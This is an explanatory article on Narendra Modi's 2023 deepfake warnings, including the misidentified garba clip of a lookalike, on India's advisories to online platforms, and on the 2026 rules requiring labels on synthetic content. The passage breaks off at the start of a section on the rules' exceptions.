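# Narendra Modi's November 2023 warnings on deepfakes and India's rules for labelling AI content

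## What Modi said in November 2023, and what prompted it

In November 2023, India's Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, warned that deepfakes could cause a crisis in the country and said he had asked the makers of ChatGPT to put warnings on them. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. India had no law specifically on deepfakes at the time, but it had general rules on what online platforms must take down. The government later sent platforms a series of letters and, in February 2026, added a duty to label AI-made content.

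Indian officials have often sought both labelling and removal at the same time. A label is a visible or audible notice that content is AI-generated, and it leaves the content up, while removal takes the content down for everyone. Modi asked for labels ten days after his government had asked platforms for removal.

### The remarks of 17 November

Modi spoke to journalists on Friday 17 November 2023 at a Diwali gathering in the Delhi headquarters of his party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). He said he had recently seen a video of himself doing garba, a folk dance from his home state of Gujarat, although he had not danced it since his schooldays, and that even people who loved him were forwarding it. According to *Modi says deepfakes can trigger big crisis*, a PTI news agency report in the Daily Excelsior, he said that a very big section of society "does not have a parallel verification system",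 and that in a country as diverse as India deepfakes could "stoke the fire of discontent". He said people generally trust anything that comes from the media, much as they respect a man in saffron robes, so he asked the journalists to teach the public what deepfakes are and what they can do. The BJP repeated that appeal the same day in a post on X, which Adhikari (2023) quotes.

He spoke in Hindi, and the English accounts of his remark about ChatGPT differ, though they clearly describe the same remark. The fullest is in The Observer Post's *PM Modi Sounds Alarm on Deepfake Technology, Urges Media to Educate Public*, where he tells ChatGPT's representatives that cigarettes carry health warnings and that AI creations should likewise carry the words "This is a deepfake", after which people may enjoy them as they please. Aditi Tandon, in The Tribune, writes that he mentioned tobacco packages and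 asked the "ChatGPT team" to mark deepfake videos so that people know they are not real. PTI uses the phrase "ChatGPT professionals", and The Quint's *New Crisis Is Emerging* uses "ChatGPT folks".

Two other versions are harder to reconcile. Deccan Herald's *Deepfakes can create bigger crisis, warns PM Modi* (2023) says he asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and does not mention cigarettes. Open's *Deepfakes and Everyday Fakes* (2023), a magazine column published a week later, mentions neither cigarettes nor the warning. It says Modi asked Altman how the technology could be monitored and got no clear answer.

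The reply he attributed to OpenAI also differs between reports. In The Observer Post's version, OpenAI's staff said that they shared the worry and did not know how to stop the misuse. In Deccan Herald's, Altman agreed that the technology could do harm. These accounts are compatible with OpenAI's people having agreed about the problem and promised nothing, and OpenAI does not accept the idea of a label in any of them. The English summary on Modi's website, narendramodi.in's *PM Modi addresses Diwali Milan programme at BJP HQ, New Delhi* (2023), includes the garba video and the appeal to the media but leaves out the request to ChatGPT.

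OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed the request. Modi probably meant his meeting with Altman in Delhi on 8 June 2023; The Quint makes that connection. Altman described the conversation to an audience the same day. According to Inc42's *Discussed AI Opportunities, Regulations During Meeting With PM Modi*, he listed the opportunities for India and the need for global regulation to prevent some of the downsides, but did not mention warnings on content. Modi's published reply to him, in narendramodi.in's *CEO of OpenAI, Sam Altman calls on PM* (2023), is about young people and digital transformation. Neither account is a full record of the meeting, so these omissions are weak evidence that Modi did not make the request. In January 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that images from its generator DALL·E 3 would carry a record of their origin, but it presented this as preparation for that year's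 elections around the world and did not mention Modi.

The cigarette comparison is easy to grasp but limited, because someone who makes a deepfake to deceive has a strong reason to remove the warning, while a smoker gains nothing by scraping off the one that the manufacturer prints on every packet. OpenAI was also an odd company to ask, since its public products in November 2023 were a chatbot and an image generator. Neither made video, and the clips that had alarmed India that month were mostly videos with one person's face swapped onto another's body.

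### The celebrity cases and the ministry's advisory

The best-known of those clips appeared in the first week of November and seemed to show the actor Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift in a black bodysuit. Somebody had put her face on footage of Zara Patel, a British-Indian social media influencer. Amitabh Bachchan, one of India's most famous film stars, called for legal action. Within days, an altered still from the film *Tiger 3* showed the actor Katrina Kaif in revealing clothes. Shortly before Modi spoke, a video appeared with the actor Kajol's face on a fashion influencer who was changing her clothes. Adhikari also lists fakes made for money, which showed the spiritual leader Sadhguru promoting an online game and the cricketers Virat Kohli and Hardik Pandya advertising betting channels.

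Modi's warnings also came while five states were holding assembly elections. The Pioneer's *PM sounds alarm on deepfake* reports that the BJP had complained about a deepfake of Shivraj Singh Chouhan, its chief minister in Madhya Pradesh. The party blamed the opposition Congress, which denied involvement.

The government had acted well before Modi's speech. On 6 November Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for IT, responded on X to the Mandanna video. On 7 November the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY, or the IT ministry) sent an advisory to the large social media companies; Outlook Business' *Centre Sends Out Advisory To Social Media Intermediaries Over Deepfakes* lists Facebook, Instagram and YouTube among the recipients. In its press notice, which FinTech BizNews' *Govt’s advisory to social media intermediaries to remove deepfakes* (2023) reproduces, the ministry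 asked platforms to make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, to ensure that users did not host them, and to remove them within 36 hours of a report. Chandrasekhar called the advisory the second of its kind in six months.

Some newspapers gave the deadline as 24 hours, probably because the ministry issued two texts. Reetu (2023), in *Govt. issued advisory to social sites to identify misinformation and deepfakes*, says a public notice followed a private advisory by a few hours. Business Standard reports that the advisory stressed a separate 24-hour limit for content that impersonates someone.

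The ministry demanded faster removal ten days before Modi spoke. Film Information's *Deepfakes* (2023), a trade item dated the day of the speech, reports that the government had already summoned the platforms and proposed a further meeting, so the talks that opened on 23 November would probably have happened without the speech. But the press notice of 7 November contains no request for labels. Adhikari credits Chandrasekhar with raising labelling on 6 November, but the words quoted from his post say only that platforms must deal with deepfakes. On this evidence, Modi himself added the call for labels to a campaign that his ministry was already running.

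### What the ministry could actually demand

Indian law calls a service that carries other people's content, such as a social media platform, an intermediary. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 gives intermediaries a safe harbour: they are not liable for what users post as long as they meet certain duties. The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021, known as the IT Rules, set out those duties.

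The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology explained how the legal provisions connect in *Protection Against Deepfake Video Crimes* (2023), a written answer to the upper house of Parliament on 8 December 2023. Rule 3(1)(b) lists the kinds of content that platforms must tell users not to post, including, at item (vii), content that impersonates another person. Rule 3(2)(b) requires a platform to take impersonating content down within 24 hours of a complaint. Under Rule 7, a platform that fails to observe the rules loses the immunity of section 79 and faces punishment under whatever other law applies. The person who made the fake may separately have committed cheating by personation with a computer, an offence under section 66D of the Act that carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees.

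None of these provisions mentions AI. They apply to a deepfake because it impersonates someone or misleads people, and they would apply to a crude photomontage for the same reason.

An advisory is a letter in which the ministry tells platforms how it reads their duties, not a rule made under the Act. In its answer, the ministry describes its advisories as drawing platforms' attention to existing provisions. Ignoring an advisory does not in itself break the law, but the letter puts a company on notice of what the government thinks the Rules require. In a later answer in the Parliament of India, on an advisory of December 2023, the government stated that platforms which fail in these duties lose their immunity "automatically". Losing this safe harbour is not a conviction, since someone would still have to show a court that the platform had broken some other law, and the court would not be bound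 by the ministry's reading. The legal risk is still serious for a company that hosts millions of strangers' posts, so platforms tend to comply with advisories more than their legal status would suggest.

### Two other speeches

Modi gave another address on 17 November, by video to the Voice of Global South Summit, a meeting of developing countries that India hosted. Some newspapers mixed up the two speeches. Kerala Kaumudi (2023) reported that he warned of deepfakes at the summit, and The Pioneer includes a sentence about using technology responsibly in its account of the Diwali event. The published text, PMIndia's *PM’s Opening Remarks during the 2nd Voice of Global South Summit*, does not contain the word "deepfake". In its one passage on AI, Modi says there is "a great need to use technology in a responsible manner" and announces an international AI summit in India the next month, where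 he would raise the idea of a watermark.

Five days later, on 22 November, Modi raised the subject internationally when he opened a virtual summit of the G20 leaders. He said that countries had to move forward understanding "how dangerous DeepFake is, for society, for the individual", and that India "firmly believes that we should work together on global regulation of A.I." These quotations come from the official translation from Hindi, published by the Embassy of India, Cairo, as *Prime Minister’s Opening remarks at the Virtual G20 Leaders’ Summit* (2023), which carries a disclaimer that it is approximate. He did not ask for labels or mention OpenAI in the speech. The Prime Minister's Office posted several lines from it on X, and its website PMIndia reproduces them. In the line on AI, Modi said that the technology should reach the people and must be safe for society. The posted lines do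 not include his warning about deepfakes.

So the request for labels rests on the Diwali remarks alone, in the versions that reporters took down.

### The garba video was real

The clip Modi used as his example was not a deepfake. The dancer was Vikas Mahante, a Mumbai actor who makes appearances as Modi's double. Hazel Gandhi (2023) identified him in *Video of Narendra Modi Lookalike Viral As PM Doing Garba*, written for BOOM, a fact-checking organisation in Mumbai, on 9 November, eight days before Modi spoke.

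Users had already commented under the posts that the man was a lookalike. Mahante's Instagram page had a video from a Diwali fair in which the background and people's clothes exactly matched the viral clip. An invitation posted by one of the organisers on 13 October had Mahante's photograph and gave the place and dates as Harrow Leisure Centre in London on 4 and 5 November. When BOOM asked him, he said, "The person in the viral video is me." Alt News, another fact-checking site, traced the clip to the same event and got confirmation from Mahante's team over WhatsApp. It also collected posts from 8 November that had spread the video. Most of them praised the Prime Minister's dancing, though one included "deepfake" among its hashtags.

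Longer quotations from Modi's speech show that he himself called the garba video AI-made, though PTI's report leaves some room for doubt because it quotes him only as saying he had seen it. In The Free Press Journal's *Came Across Video Showing Me Singing Garba*, he credits "the power of Artificial Intelligence" with making him appear to dance, and The Observer Post's version is much the same. After the speech Mahante came forward again, as the Hindustan Times reported on 21 November in *PM doppelganger says it's him in garba clip* (Naik, 2023). He told Kerala Kaumudi he was saddened that the Prime Minister had taken the dance for a deepfake. That newspaper had earlier named Mahante as the dancer but still reported that AI had converted his performance into Modi's.

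The label that Modi asked for, applied correctly, would not have shown viewers that the man in this clip was someone else. The clip was filmed with a camera, so no maker of an AI tool would have labelled it, and a platform's detection software should, correctly, have found no signs of AI. Viewers who had learned to expect labels on AI content would have rightly concluded that the unlabelled footage was genuine, and many would have gone on to conclude that the man in it was Modi. A false alarm from the software would have steered people away from that mistake, but only by wrongly labelling a real man's performance as AI-generated.

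Provenance metadata, data embedded in a file to record where it came from and whether AI made or altered it, might have helped a little more. A record of the place and date of filming would have shown that the dancer was in Harrow in early November, but not who he was. People needed to be told that he was a lookalike, and the fact-checkers had published that. The rule against impersonation applies regardless of how a clip was made, but it is hardly aimed at a hired double at a Diwali fair, and the false claim was in captions that other people wrote.

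### Objections to labels, and a reply

In The Quint's *PM Modi Asked for Deepfakes To Be Labelled*, Karen Rebelo, BOOM's deputy editor, and Ilma Hasan, a senior editor at the fact-checking unit Logically Facts, argued against relying on labels. Rebelo said anyone can crop a visible label out of a photograph or trim it from a video. Hidden marks can be removed too, she said, because most social media and messaging services strip the metadata from uploaded files. Hasan added that software for removing watermarks was already available on the dark web. Adobe, Microsoft and Google were backing C2PA, a shared standard for recording provenance, but she said the makers of open-source AI tools "can't be forced" to use it.

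Rebelo also worried about how talk of deepfakes affects trust in real recordings. Once the public knows that any recording might be fake, a dishonest person can dismiss a real one, a benefit that two law professors named the "liar's dividend". The Quint's example is Palanivel Thiagarajan, a politician in Tamil Nadu, who said in July 2023 that audio clips in which he seemed to accuse his own party of corruption were AI fabrications. Modi's garba story is a harmless version of this, since he had nothing to hide when he mistook real footage for AI output in front of journalists.

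Modi said that people who loved him were forwarding the video, and they were not trying to deceive anyone. A label that survives ordinary forwarding is useful to such people even if a determined forger can defeat it. In 2024 another video of Modi dancing circulated, and unlike the garba clip, it was AI-made. BOOM could say so with confidence because Viggle, the free tool used to make it, had left a watermark in the bottom right corner. The watermark settled the question at a glance, although the footage's lack of realism was also a clue.

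The problem of stripped metadata also looks less permanent than Rebelo suggested. Platforms remove the data when they process images, and they can change that process by choice or if a law requires it. And some methods of identifying AI images don't depend on metadata. OpenAI said in January 2024 that it was testing a detector for DALL·E images and that early results were promising, even when the images had been edited in common ways. The tests were internal, and the detector covered only images made with DALL·E.

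Hasan herself thought that work on labels should continue, as long as no strategy relied mainly on them, and that seems about right. Labels work well against careless sharing of content from mainstream tools, and a legal duty like the one India adopted in 2026 could extend them to companies that would not have volunteered. They help much less against someone who runs an open-source model at home and means to deceive, because that person will not add a label. Unlabelled fakes also become more convincing as the public comes to trust labels.

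## Meetings and advisories, November 2023 to May 2024

Six days after Modi's Diwali remarks, his IT ministers began meeting with the platforms. By the spring of 2024 they had promised a regulation, which did not appear, and sent three more advisories. The ministry first asked for labels on AI-made content in a March 2024 letter. In the same letter, the ministry told companies to get government permission before releasing unfinished AI models, which was the main reason it drew attention.

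### Two meetings in two days

On 23 November Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for IT, met social media companies, academics who work on AI, and Nasscom, India's technology trade association. Afterwards he called deepfakes "a threat to democracy" because they weaken trust in society and its institutions. According to Outlook Business' *IT Ministry To Draft Regulations On Deepfakes*, he said the ministry would start drafting a regulation that day and consult the public on it later. The regulation could be a new law or a change to an existing one. Those at the meeting also agreed to produce "clear actionable items" in about ten days.

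Storyboard18's *Deepfakes threat govt social media cos Nasscom together identify four pillars* lists four areas for this work: detecting deepfakes, stopping their spread, improving ways to report them, and raising public awareness. The list omits labelling, which the Prime Minister had asked for less than a week earlier. Vaishnaw did not rule out penalties, and Storyboard18's *MeitY gives 7 day deadline to social media platforms* (2023) says the rules were meant to penalise both the platforms and the people who upload deepfakes. The official account in Governance Now's *Deepfake* is softer, describing government, academics, companies and Nasscom working on the problem together.

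When reporters raised encrypted services such as WhatsApp, Vaishnaw said the professors at the meeting had made clear that detecting deepfakes was "no longer a difficult task", and that the platforms thought they could do it without breaching privacy. That was optimistic. In the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that runs a deepfake analysis service, says detection tools give a signal at best, because they often work only on fakes made in a particular way. An encrypted service also cannot read the files its users send, so a detector would probably have to run on users' phones.

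The next day Vaishnaw's deputy, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, held a separate closed-door meeting with the platforms. *India warns Facebook, YouTube to enforce rules to deter deepfakes* (2023), a Reuters report, cites two people as saying he warned the companies to remind users repeatedly that Indian law forbids deepfakes, obscenity and misinformation. He complained that many had not updated their terms of use since the government changed the rules in 2022. PYMNTS, summarising the Reuters report, adds that he called the demand "non-negotiable" and was ready to issue formal orders if the companies did not act voluntarily.

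Chandrasekhar publicly gave the platforms seven days to align their terms of use with Rule 3(1)(b), which lists prohibited content. He said the ministry would appoint an officer and expect full compliance, according to ANI's *Platforms must align terms of use with 12 area prohibited* (2023). He also encouraged people harmed by deepfakes to file a First Information Report, the document that opens a criminal case with the Indian police. The ministry would help them file it, according to IANS's *Centre gives 7-day deadline to social media platforms to address deepfakes*.

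### New regulation or existing rules

Vaishnaw thought the law had a gap, while Chandrasekhar thought the platforms were not following the existing law. They differed partly in emphasis, since Chandrasekhar also said that a future law was "certainly required" because the IT Act was 23 years old. But he said the companies had all agreed that the current rules imposed adequate duties on them over deepfakes. A day earlier, by Vaishnaw's account, the companies had "understood the need for much heavier regulation". Both accounts are ministers' versions of what companies said in private to a government that can take away their immunity. If either answer was sincere, it was probably the one they gave Chandrasekhar, since rewriting terms of use costs far less than building detectors.

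Outside the government, opinion was similarly divided. In *Can India tackle deepfakes?* (Krishnan, 2023), Pranesh Prakash, a co-founder of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, said that India already had laws against fraud and impersonation, and that the government needed to say what gap it wanted to fill. Anushka Jain of Digital Futures Lab, a research group, and the lawyer Pavan Duggal both saw a gap. Duggal said it was hard to identify whoever first made or sent a deepfake, partly because service providers feared they would lose their safe harbour if they shared such information.

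Prakash's point is a good one about fraud, but it does not cover labelling, which the existing rules did not require. Perfect enforcement would have removed more deepfakes without getting any of them labelled. Modi's request therefore needed something like Vaishnaw's regulation, but Chandrasekhar's approach won for the time being. Chambers' *Investing in AI in India* notes that the ministry kept telling Parliament that the existing law was adequate for deepfakes.

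### Eleven categories and three deadlines

News reports of the 24 November meeting differ on how quickly the existing rules required platforms to remove prohibited content. Chandrasekhar spoke of 12 prohibited types. IANS reported a deadline of 24 hours after a user's complaint, and Storyboard18 reported 36 hours.

MeitY's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), as amended in April 2023, lists 11 items in Rule 3(1)(b). Chandrasekhar dated his 12 harms to October 2022, when the list had only nine items. The April 2023 amendment replaced the last of them with three, two of which concern online games. Impersonation is item (vi) in the amended version, but in a parliamentary answer in December 2023 the ministry called it item (vii), its number in the original 2021 text.

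Both deadlines exist, but neither applies to user complaints in general:

| Who asks for removal | What the content is | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court or an authorised government agency | Unlawful information | 36 hours |
| The person shown, or someone acting for them | Nudity, sexual acts or impersonation, including "artificially morphed images" | 24 hours |
| Any user | Most of the categories in Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours |

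In 2023, an actor who complained about a deepfake of herself could expect it to be removed within a day, while a stranger who reported the same video as misinformation might have to wait three days.

### The review of 5 December

Chandrasekhar called the platforms back on 5 December. Unnamed sources in PTI's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* said some had complied and others had shown "lethargy". Users often could not easily find the list of prohibited content, and some companies had only partly covered subjects such as impersonation and misleading information. Storyboard18's *India grants a week’s reprieve for social media platforms to combat deepfakes* also reports that he pointed to "only partial compliance".

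Officials reminded the companies that the 11 categories correspond to offences in the Indian Penal Code, so a deepfake could already lead to prosecution for forgery. They gave the slower companies seven more days. Chandrasekhar promised advisories within two days and said amended rules were under active consideration.

Compliance here mostly meant the wording and visibility of terms of use, which are easy to check but a poor measure of whether deepfakes were becoming rarer. PTI's sources gave no figures for how many deepfakes the platforms had found or removed. The ministry also missed its own deadlines. The advisory took three weeks, and late in December *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (JURIST, 2023) noted that Vaishnaw had still not presented a draft. The ministry did not publish draft labelling rules until October 2025.

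### Modi's watermark question

Modi raised the marking of AI content again on 12 December, when he opened the annual summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 29 countries, in New Delhi. He named deepfakes, data theft and terrorists getting hold of AI tools among the dangers of AI. He asked whether a "software watermark" could mark any information or product as AI-generated, according to narendramodi.in's *PM inaugurates annual Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Summit* (2023).

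The watermark idea was broader than the request Modi had described in November, which was for a plain-language warning on deepfakes. A watermark can be invisible and readable only by software, in which case it doesn't warn someone watching a clip. Modi raised watermarking as one of several open questions and did not propose a rule. The other questions included how long companies should test AI tools before release and whether auditors could sort the tools into red, yellow and green.

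Google had already said it would work with the Indian government on deepfakes. Before the summit, Michaela Browning, an executive at Google Asia Pacific, said there was "no silver bullet" against deepfakes and called for collaboration and risk assessment. Jency Jacob, BOOM's managing editor, told Krishnan that governments around the world had yet to produce anything that sounded like a plan.

### The advisory of 26 December

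The ministry did not share the full advisory with the press, but its contents are fairly clear from PIB's press release, *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, and from the nine points the ministry later gave both houses of Parliament in MeitY's *Regulating AI and Deepfakes* (2024) and *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024).

Most of it concerns what platforms must tell their users. Platforms should explain in clear language what content is prohibited when users first register, at every login, and whenever they upload or share something. They should also warn users of the criminal penalties that may apply. Their terms of service must state that platforms are obliged to report legal violations to the police under the relevant laws.

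The other points concern what platforms do with content and complaints:

- They should identify and remove misinformation and impersonation, including deepfakes.
- Users, victims and people acting for them should have a simple way to report violations, including from inside the app.
- Platforms must obey the Grievance Appellate Committees, the government-appointed panels that hear appeals against platforms' decisions, within the time each order sets, and publish a report.
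- They should take extra steps to keep out advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps.

The last of the nine points is a warning that platforms which do not comply will lose their safe harbour.

Neither the press release nor the parliamentary answers mention a duty to label. The ministry introduced its nine points with "inter alia", so the full letter could contain more. But when the ministry asked for labels in March, it presented them as an addition to the December advisory, which very probably did not include them.

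The ministry described all this as compliance with existing rules, but the reminders went well beyond them. The IT Rules require a platform to inform users of its terms at least once a year, while someone who opens an app several times a day would have seen the December notice each time. The ministry could reply that Rule 3(1)(b) also requires "reasonable efforts" to stop users posting prohibited content, and that reminders are part of such efforts. Still, a court seems unlikely to take away a company's immunity for reminding its users only monthly.

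Chandrasekhar said the advisory contained procedures that the industry had agreed to at his two meetings. He also said Modi's speech had prompted those meetings, but the advisory is closer to the one the ministry issued on 7 November than to anything Modi asked for.

Prateek Waghre, then head of the digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, objected to the rules behind the advisory. He told the Reuters Institute that the government had never explained what would count as reasonable efforts. It had not defined misinformation either. The rule covers misinformation that someone "knowingly and intentionally" communicates, although "misinformation" usually implies that the person sharing it does not know it is false. A platform that fears losing its safe harbour will tend to remove a post when it is unsure whether the rule applies.

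### The advisories of March 2024

In February 2024 an X user posted the answer Google's chatbot, Gemini, gave when asked whether Modi was a fascist. The answer included the claim that he had been "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". Similar questions about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had reportedly produced no clear answer. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that this violated the IT Rules and the criminal law. Google replied that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and political topics, and Chandrasekhar answered that this did not exempt platforms from the law.

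On 1 March the ministry issued a new advisory. Its text, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), does not mention Gemini, but Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the advisory to Gemini and describes it as part of growing scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the national election. The ministry's phrase about "unreliable" AI models resembles the wording of Google's apology.

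Under the best-known clause, companies could offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users only with the government's explicit permission and a notice that the output might be wrong. The ministry suggested a "consent popup" for that notice. It also told platforms to make sure their AI tools did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the electoral process, and gave them 15 days to report on what they had done.

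In a separate paragraph on AI-made content, the ministry addressed companies whose software lets people create or alter text, audio or video that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake. It advised that such content be "labeled or embedded with a permanent unique metadata or identifier". This was the first time the ministry had put something like Modi's request to the platforms in writing, three and a half months after he made it.

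The advisory still fell short of requiring a visible warning like the one on cigarette packets, because the word "or" allowed a company to rely on hidden data and show the viewer nothing. Much of the paragraph is about tracing, since the identifier was to reveal which company's software had made the content, or who the user or first creator was. That would help the police more than it would help a viewer deciding whether to believe a video.

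#### The objections and the second version

The permission clause alarmed start-ups, which called the advisory backward-looking and said it would hold back AI in India, according to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models*. Chandrasekhar responded on X that the advisory applied only to significant platforms. But its text was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms", and a minister's posts have no legal force, as Tripathy (2024) points out in *Analysis*.

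Arya Tripathy, a lawyer, thought the clause arguably exceeded the government's powers, since nothing in the IT Act lets it license AI models. The clause was also unworkable, because the ministry had not said what counts as tested, who would do the testing, or how a company should apply. Even the most widely used models make mistakes, so the clause, read literally, could have covered all of them.

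The ministry replaced the letter on 15 March and no longer asked companies to get permission or submit a status report. They could offer an unreliable model as long as they told users about its flaws. The ministry kept its request for labels or metadata, as Outlook Business reported in *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content*. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the two letters, finds that the ministry extended this request so that the label or metadata would also identify anyone who later changed the content.

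Commentators disagree on whom the second letter covered. JSA reads it as applying to every intermediary and platform. Mondaq says the ministry reportedly sent it to eight large companies and still required them to get permission. The permission claim conflicts with both JSA and Tripathy and is probably a mistake. Tripathy advised all intermediaries to take the letter seriously until the ministry clarified it.

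JSA noted that the ministry had asked for labels without saying what form it would accept. Tripathy thought that "synthetic" information could include much of what people generate with AI tools, and that tagging it would be slow and expensive. An advisory is also not binding, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* notes, so a company could ignore the paragraph on labels without breaking any rule.

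Within weeks of the dispute, Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer in India, "out of an abundance of caution". The restriction helped Google avoid further controversy but did not involve labelling AI content.

### Deepfakes in the 2024 election

India voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. The parties used AI heavily, to deliver speeches in several languages, send voters personalised videos and recreate dead leaders on video. They also used it to mock each other. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* describes a Congress video that put Modi's face and cloned voice into a hit song called "Thief", mocking his closeness to the industrialist Gautam Adani. The BJP made one that put the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi's face on an ally's body.

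Police investigated fake videos of two of Modi's top aides and arrested some Congress workers over them, according to *Fake videos of Modi aides trigger political showdown in India election* (Vengattil, Sharma and Sadam, 2024). Modi said that people were using fake voices to attribute to leaders "statements that we have never even thought of", and called this a conspiracy to create tension.

On 6 May 2024, an X user with the handle Atheist_Krishna posted an animated video of Modi dancing on a stage before a cheering crowd, and wrote that he was posting it because he knew "THE DICTATOR" would not have him arrested. Modi reposted it. "Like all of you, I also enjoyed seeing myself dance," he wrote, and he praised such creativity at the height of an election (PTI, *PM Modi reacts with humour to animated video showing him dancing*, 2024).

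A nearly identical video showed Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal and a rival of Modi's, dancing to parts of her own speech about people who had left her party for his. The Kolkata police ordered those responsible to give their names and addresses. The Tribune's *Viral Mamata Banerjee meme* dates that demand before Modi's post, so his good-humoured post may also have been meant to embarrass Banerjee, whose state government oversaw the police.

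Modi's reactions that spring were consistent, because the clips of his aides could have misled voters, while hardly anyone would have taken the dancing cartoon for real footage. The Kolkata police did not draw that distinction. According to Reuters' *Dance videos of Modi, rival turn up AI heat in India election*, they said the Banerjee video could "affect law and order" and told another X user, SoldierSaffron7, to delete it or face "strict penal action". In its March advisories, the government had asked for identifiers that would lead back to the creator of such a clip. The user refused to take it down and told Reuters, "They can't trace (me)."

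## The labelling rules, from the October 2025 draft to February 2026

The IT ministry published draft labelling rules in October 2025, almost two years after Vaishnaw said that drafting would begin that day. The ministry most likely delayed because it did not think it needed new rules. In November 2024 a member of the upper house asked which legal frameworks it was considering for deepfakes. MeitY's reply, *Initiatives to Counter Deepfake Technology* (2024), began with the IT Act and the existing rules. The ministry was under some pressure from the Delhi High Court, where the lawyer Chaitanya Rohilla and the journalist Rajat Sharma had filed separate petitions asking for deepfakes to be regulated. That same month the ministry told the court it had set up a committee on the subject.

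### The October 2025 draft

The draft, MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025), introduced the term "synthetically generated information", or synthetic content for short. The term covered any information that someone had "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered" with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true".

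The draft's definition was very broad, because what the IT Act calls "information" includes text, sound, images and software, and the draft had no exceptions for ordinary editing. A phone camera merges several exposures and corrects the colours, so even a genuine holiday photograph would fit the definition, as it is algorithmically altered and appears authentic. *Proposed Rules for AI-Generated Content Amid Deepfake Concerns*, by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, gives autocorrected text and photo filters as examples. The firm warned that accurate information could count as synthetic merely because of the tools used to produce it.

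Companies whose tools create or alter such content would have had to put a notice on it covering at least 10 per cent of the visual display. On a video, that is equivalent to a band across the full width and a tenth of the height. In audio, the notice had to come during the first 10 per cent of the running time, or the first twelve minutes of a two-hour audiobook. The wording leaves unclear whether the notice had to last for that whole period or only be played at some point during it.

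The ministry took the phrase "permanent unique metadata or identifier" from its March 2024 advisory, which had let companies use hidden data alone. The draft still let a company choose between a label, metadata and an identifier, but it closed that gap by requiring that people be able to see or hear whichever the company chose. This was a clumsy fix, because metadata is normally invisible.

The draft also required the largest social media platforms to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic, check the answers, and label any synthetic uploads they found. The ministry later kept these requirements with little change.

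### What the consultation changed

According to the civic-technology group Tattle (2025), which commented on the draft in December, the ministry wrote in its background note that it aimed to stop people from using deepfakes to spread misinformation, damage reputations, influence elections or commit fraud. The draft's definition was much broader than this aim, since it also covered harmless content such as an autocorrected email.

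The human rights organisation WITNESS proposed new wording rule by rule, starting with the definition. Its *Submission on the Draft amendments to IT Rules, 2021* (2025) also referred the ministry to the transparency article of the European Union's AI Act, a Californian law that it says takes a "layered approach", and a framework that Brazil was still developing. Nishith Desai Associates also made a submission.

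The ministry relaxed the two parts of the draft that were hardest to comply with. It dropped the 10 per cent minimum, and it narrowed the definition and added exceptions. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates writes in *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026) that the final text appears to reflect several suggestions from the firm and others. The firm has an obvious interest in thinking so, but Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* also describes the narrower definition as a response to stakeholders' concerns.

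In other respects the final rules were stricter than the draft. The draft required only the largest social media platforms and companies whose tools make or alter synthetic content to label it. The final rules extend this duty to other services through which people publish or share such content. Nishith Desai Associates thinks this could bring in messaging and cloud storage services. The ministry also added a list of prohibited synthetic content and much shorter deadlines for removal. Neither was in the October draft, so people who commented on it had no chance to object to them.

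Vaishnaw had given some warning of the deadlines. He told the lower house of Parliament that draft rules would bring faster takedowns as well as labels, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*. Some industry bodies still asked the ministry for a consultation on the deadlines after it had issued the final rules. AMCHAM India, the lobby group for American companies in India, calls the intent of the amendment sound in *Trust, Traceability and Transparency* (2026), but says several provisions raise operational and legal questions.

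### What counts as synthetic content

The ministry notified the amendment in the official gazette on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February. That gave large platforms only ten days to change how they handle uploads. The ministry seems to have been in a hurry too, since MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), issued on 26 February, fixed two passages that had cited India's new code of criminal procedure and left out its new penal code.

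Under the final definition, content is synthetic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is audio, visual or audio-visual.
- Someone has created or altered it artificially or algorithmically, using a computer.
- It appears "real, authentic or true".
- It shows a person or event in a way that viewers would probably find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

The definition does not mention AI, so a skilled forgery made by hand in photo-editing software could qualify. An obvious cartoon does not qualify, and the dancing videos of Modi and Mamata Banerjee from the 2024 election would probably not have needed a label. Nishith Desai Associates expects satire and re-enactments to be harder to classify, because people differ in what they believe is real.

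Whether commentators say plain text is covered depends partly on which version they are discussing. Mondaq's *AI and Accountability* notes that AI-written text could have fallen under the draft by itself. The final rules exclude it because text is neither audio nor visual in the sense of the first condition, and the ministry confirms this in its published answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs). A news article written entirely by a chatbot therefore needs no label. A misleading caption can make a synthetic video more deceptive, but it does not turn real footage into synthetic content, so the rules would not cover the garba video from 2023 either.

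#### The exceptions

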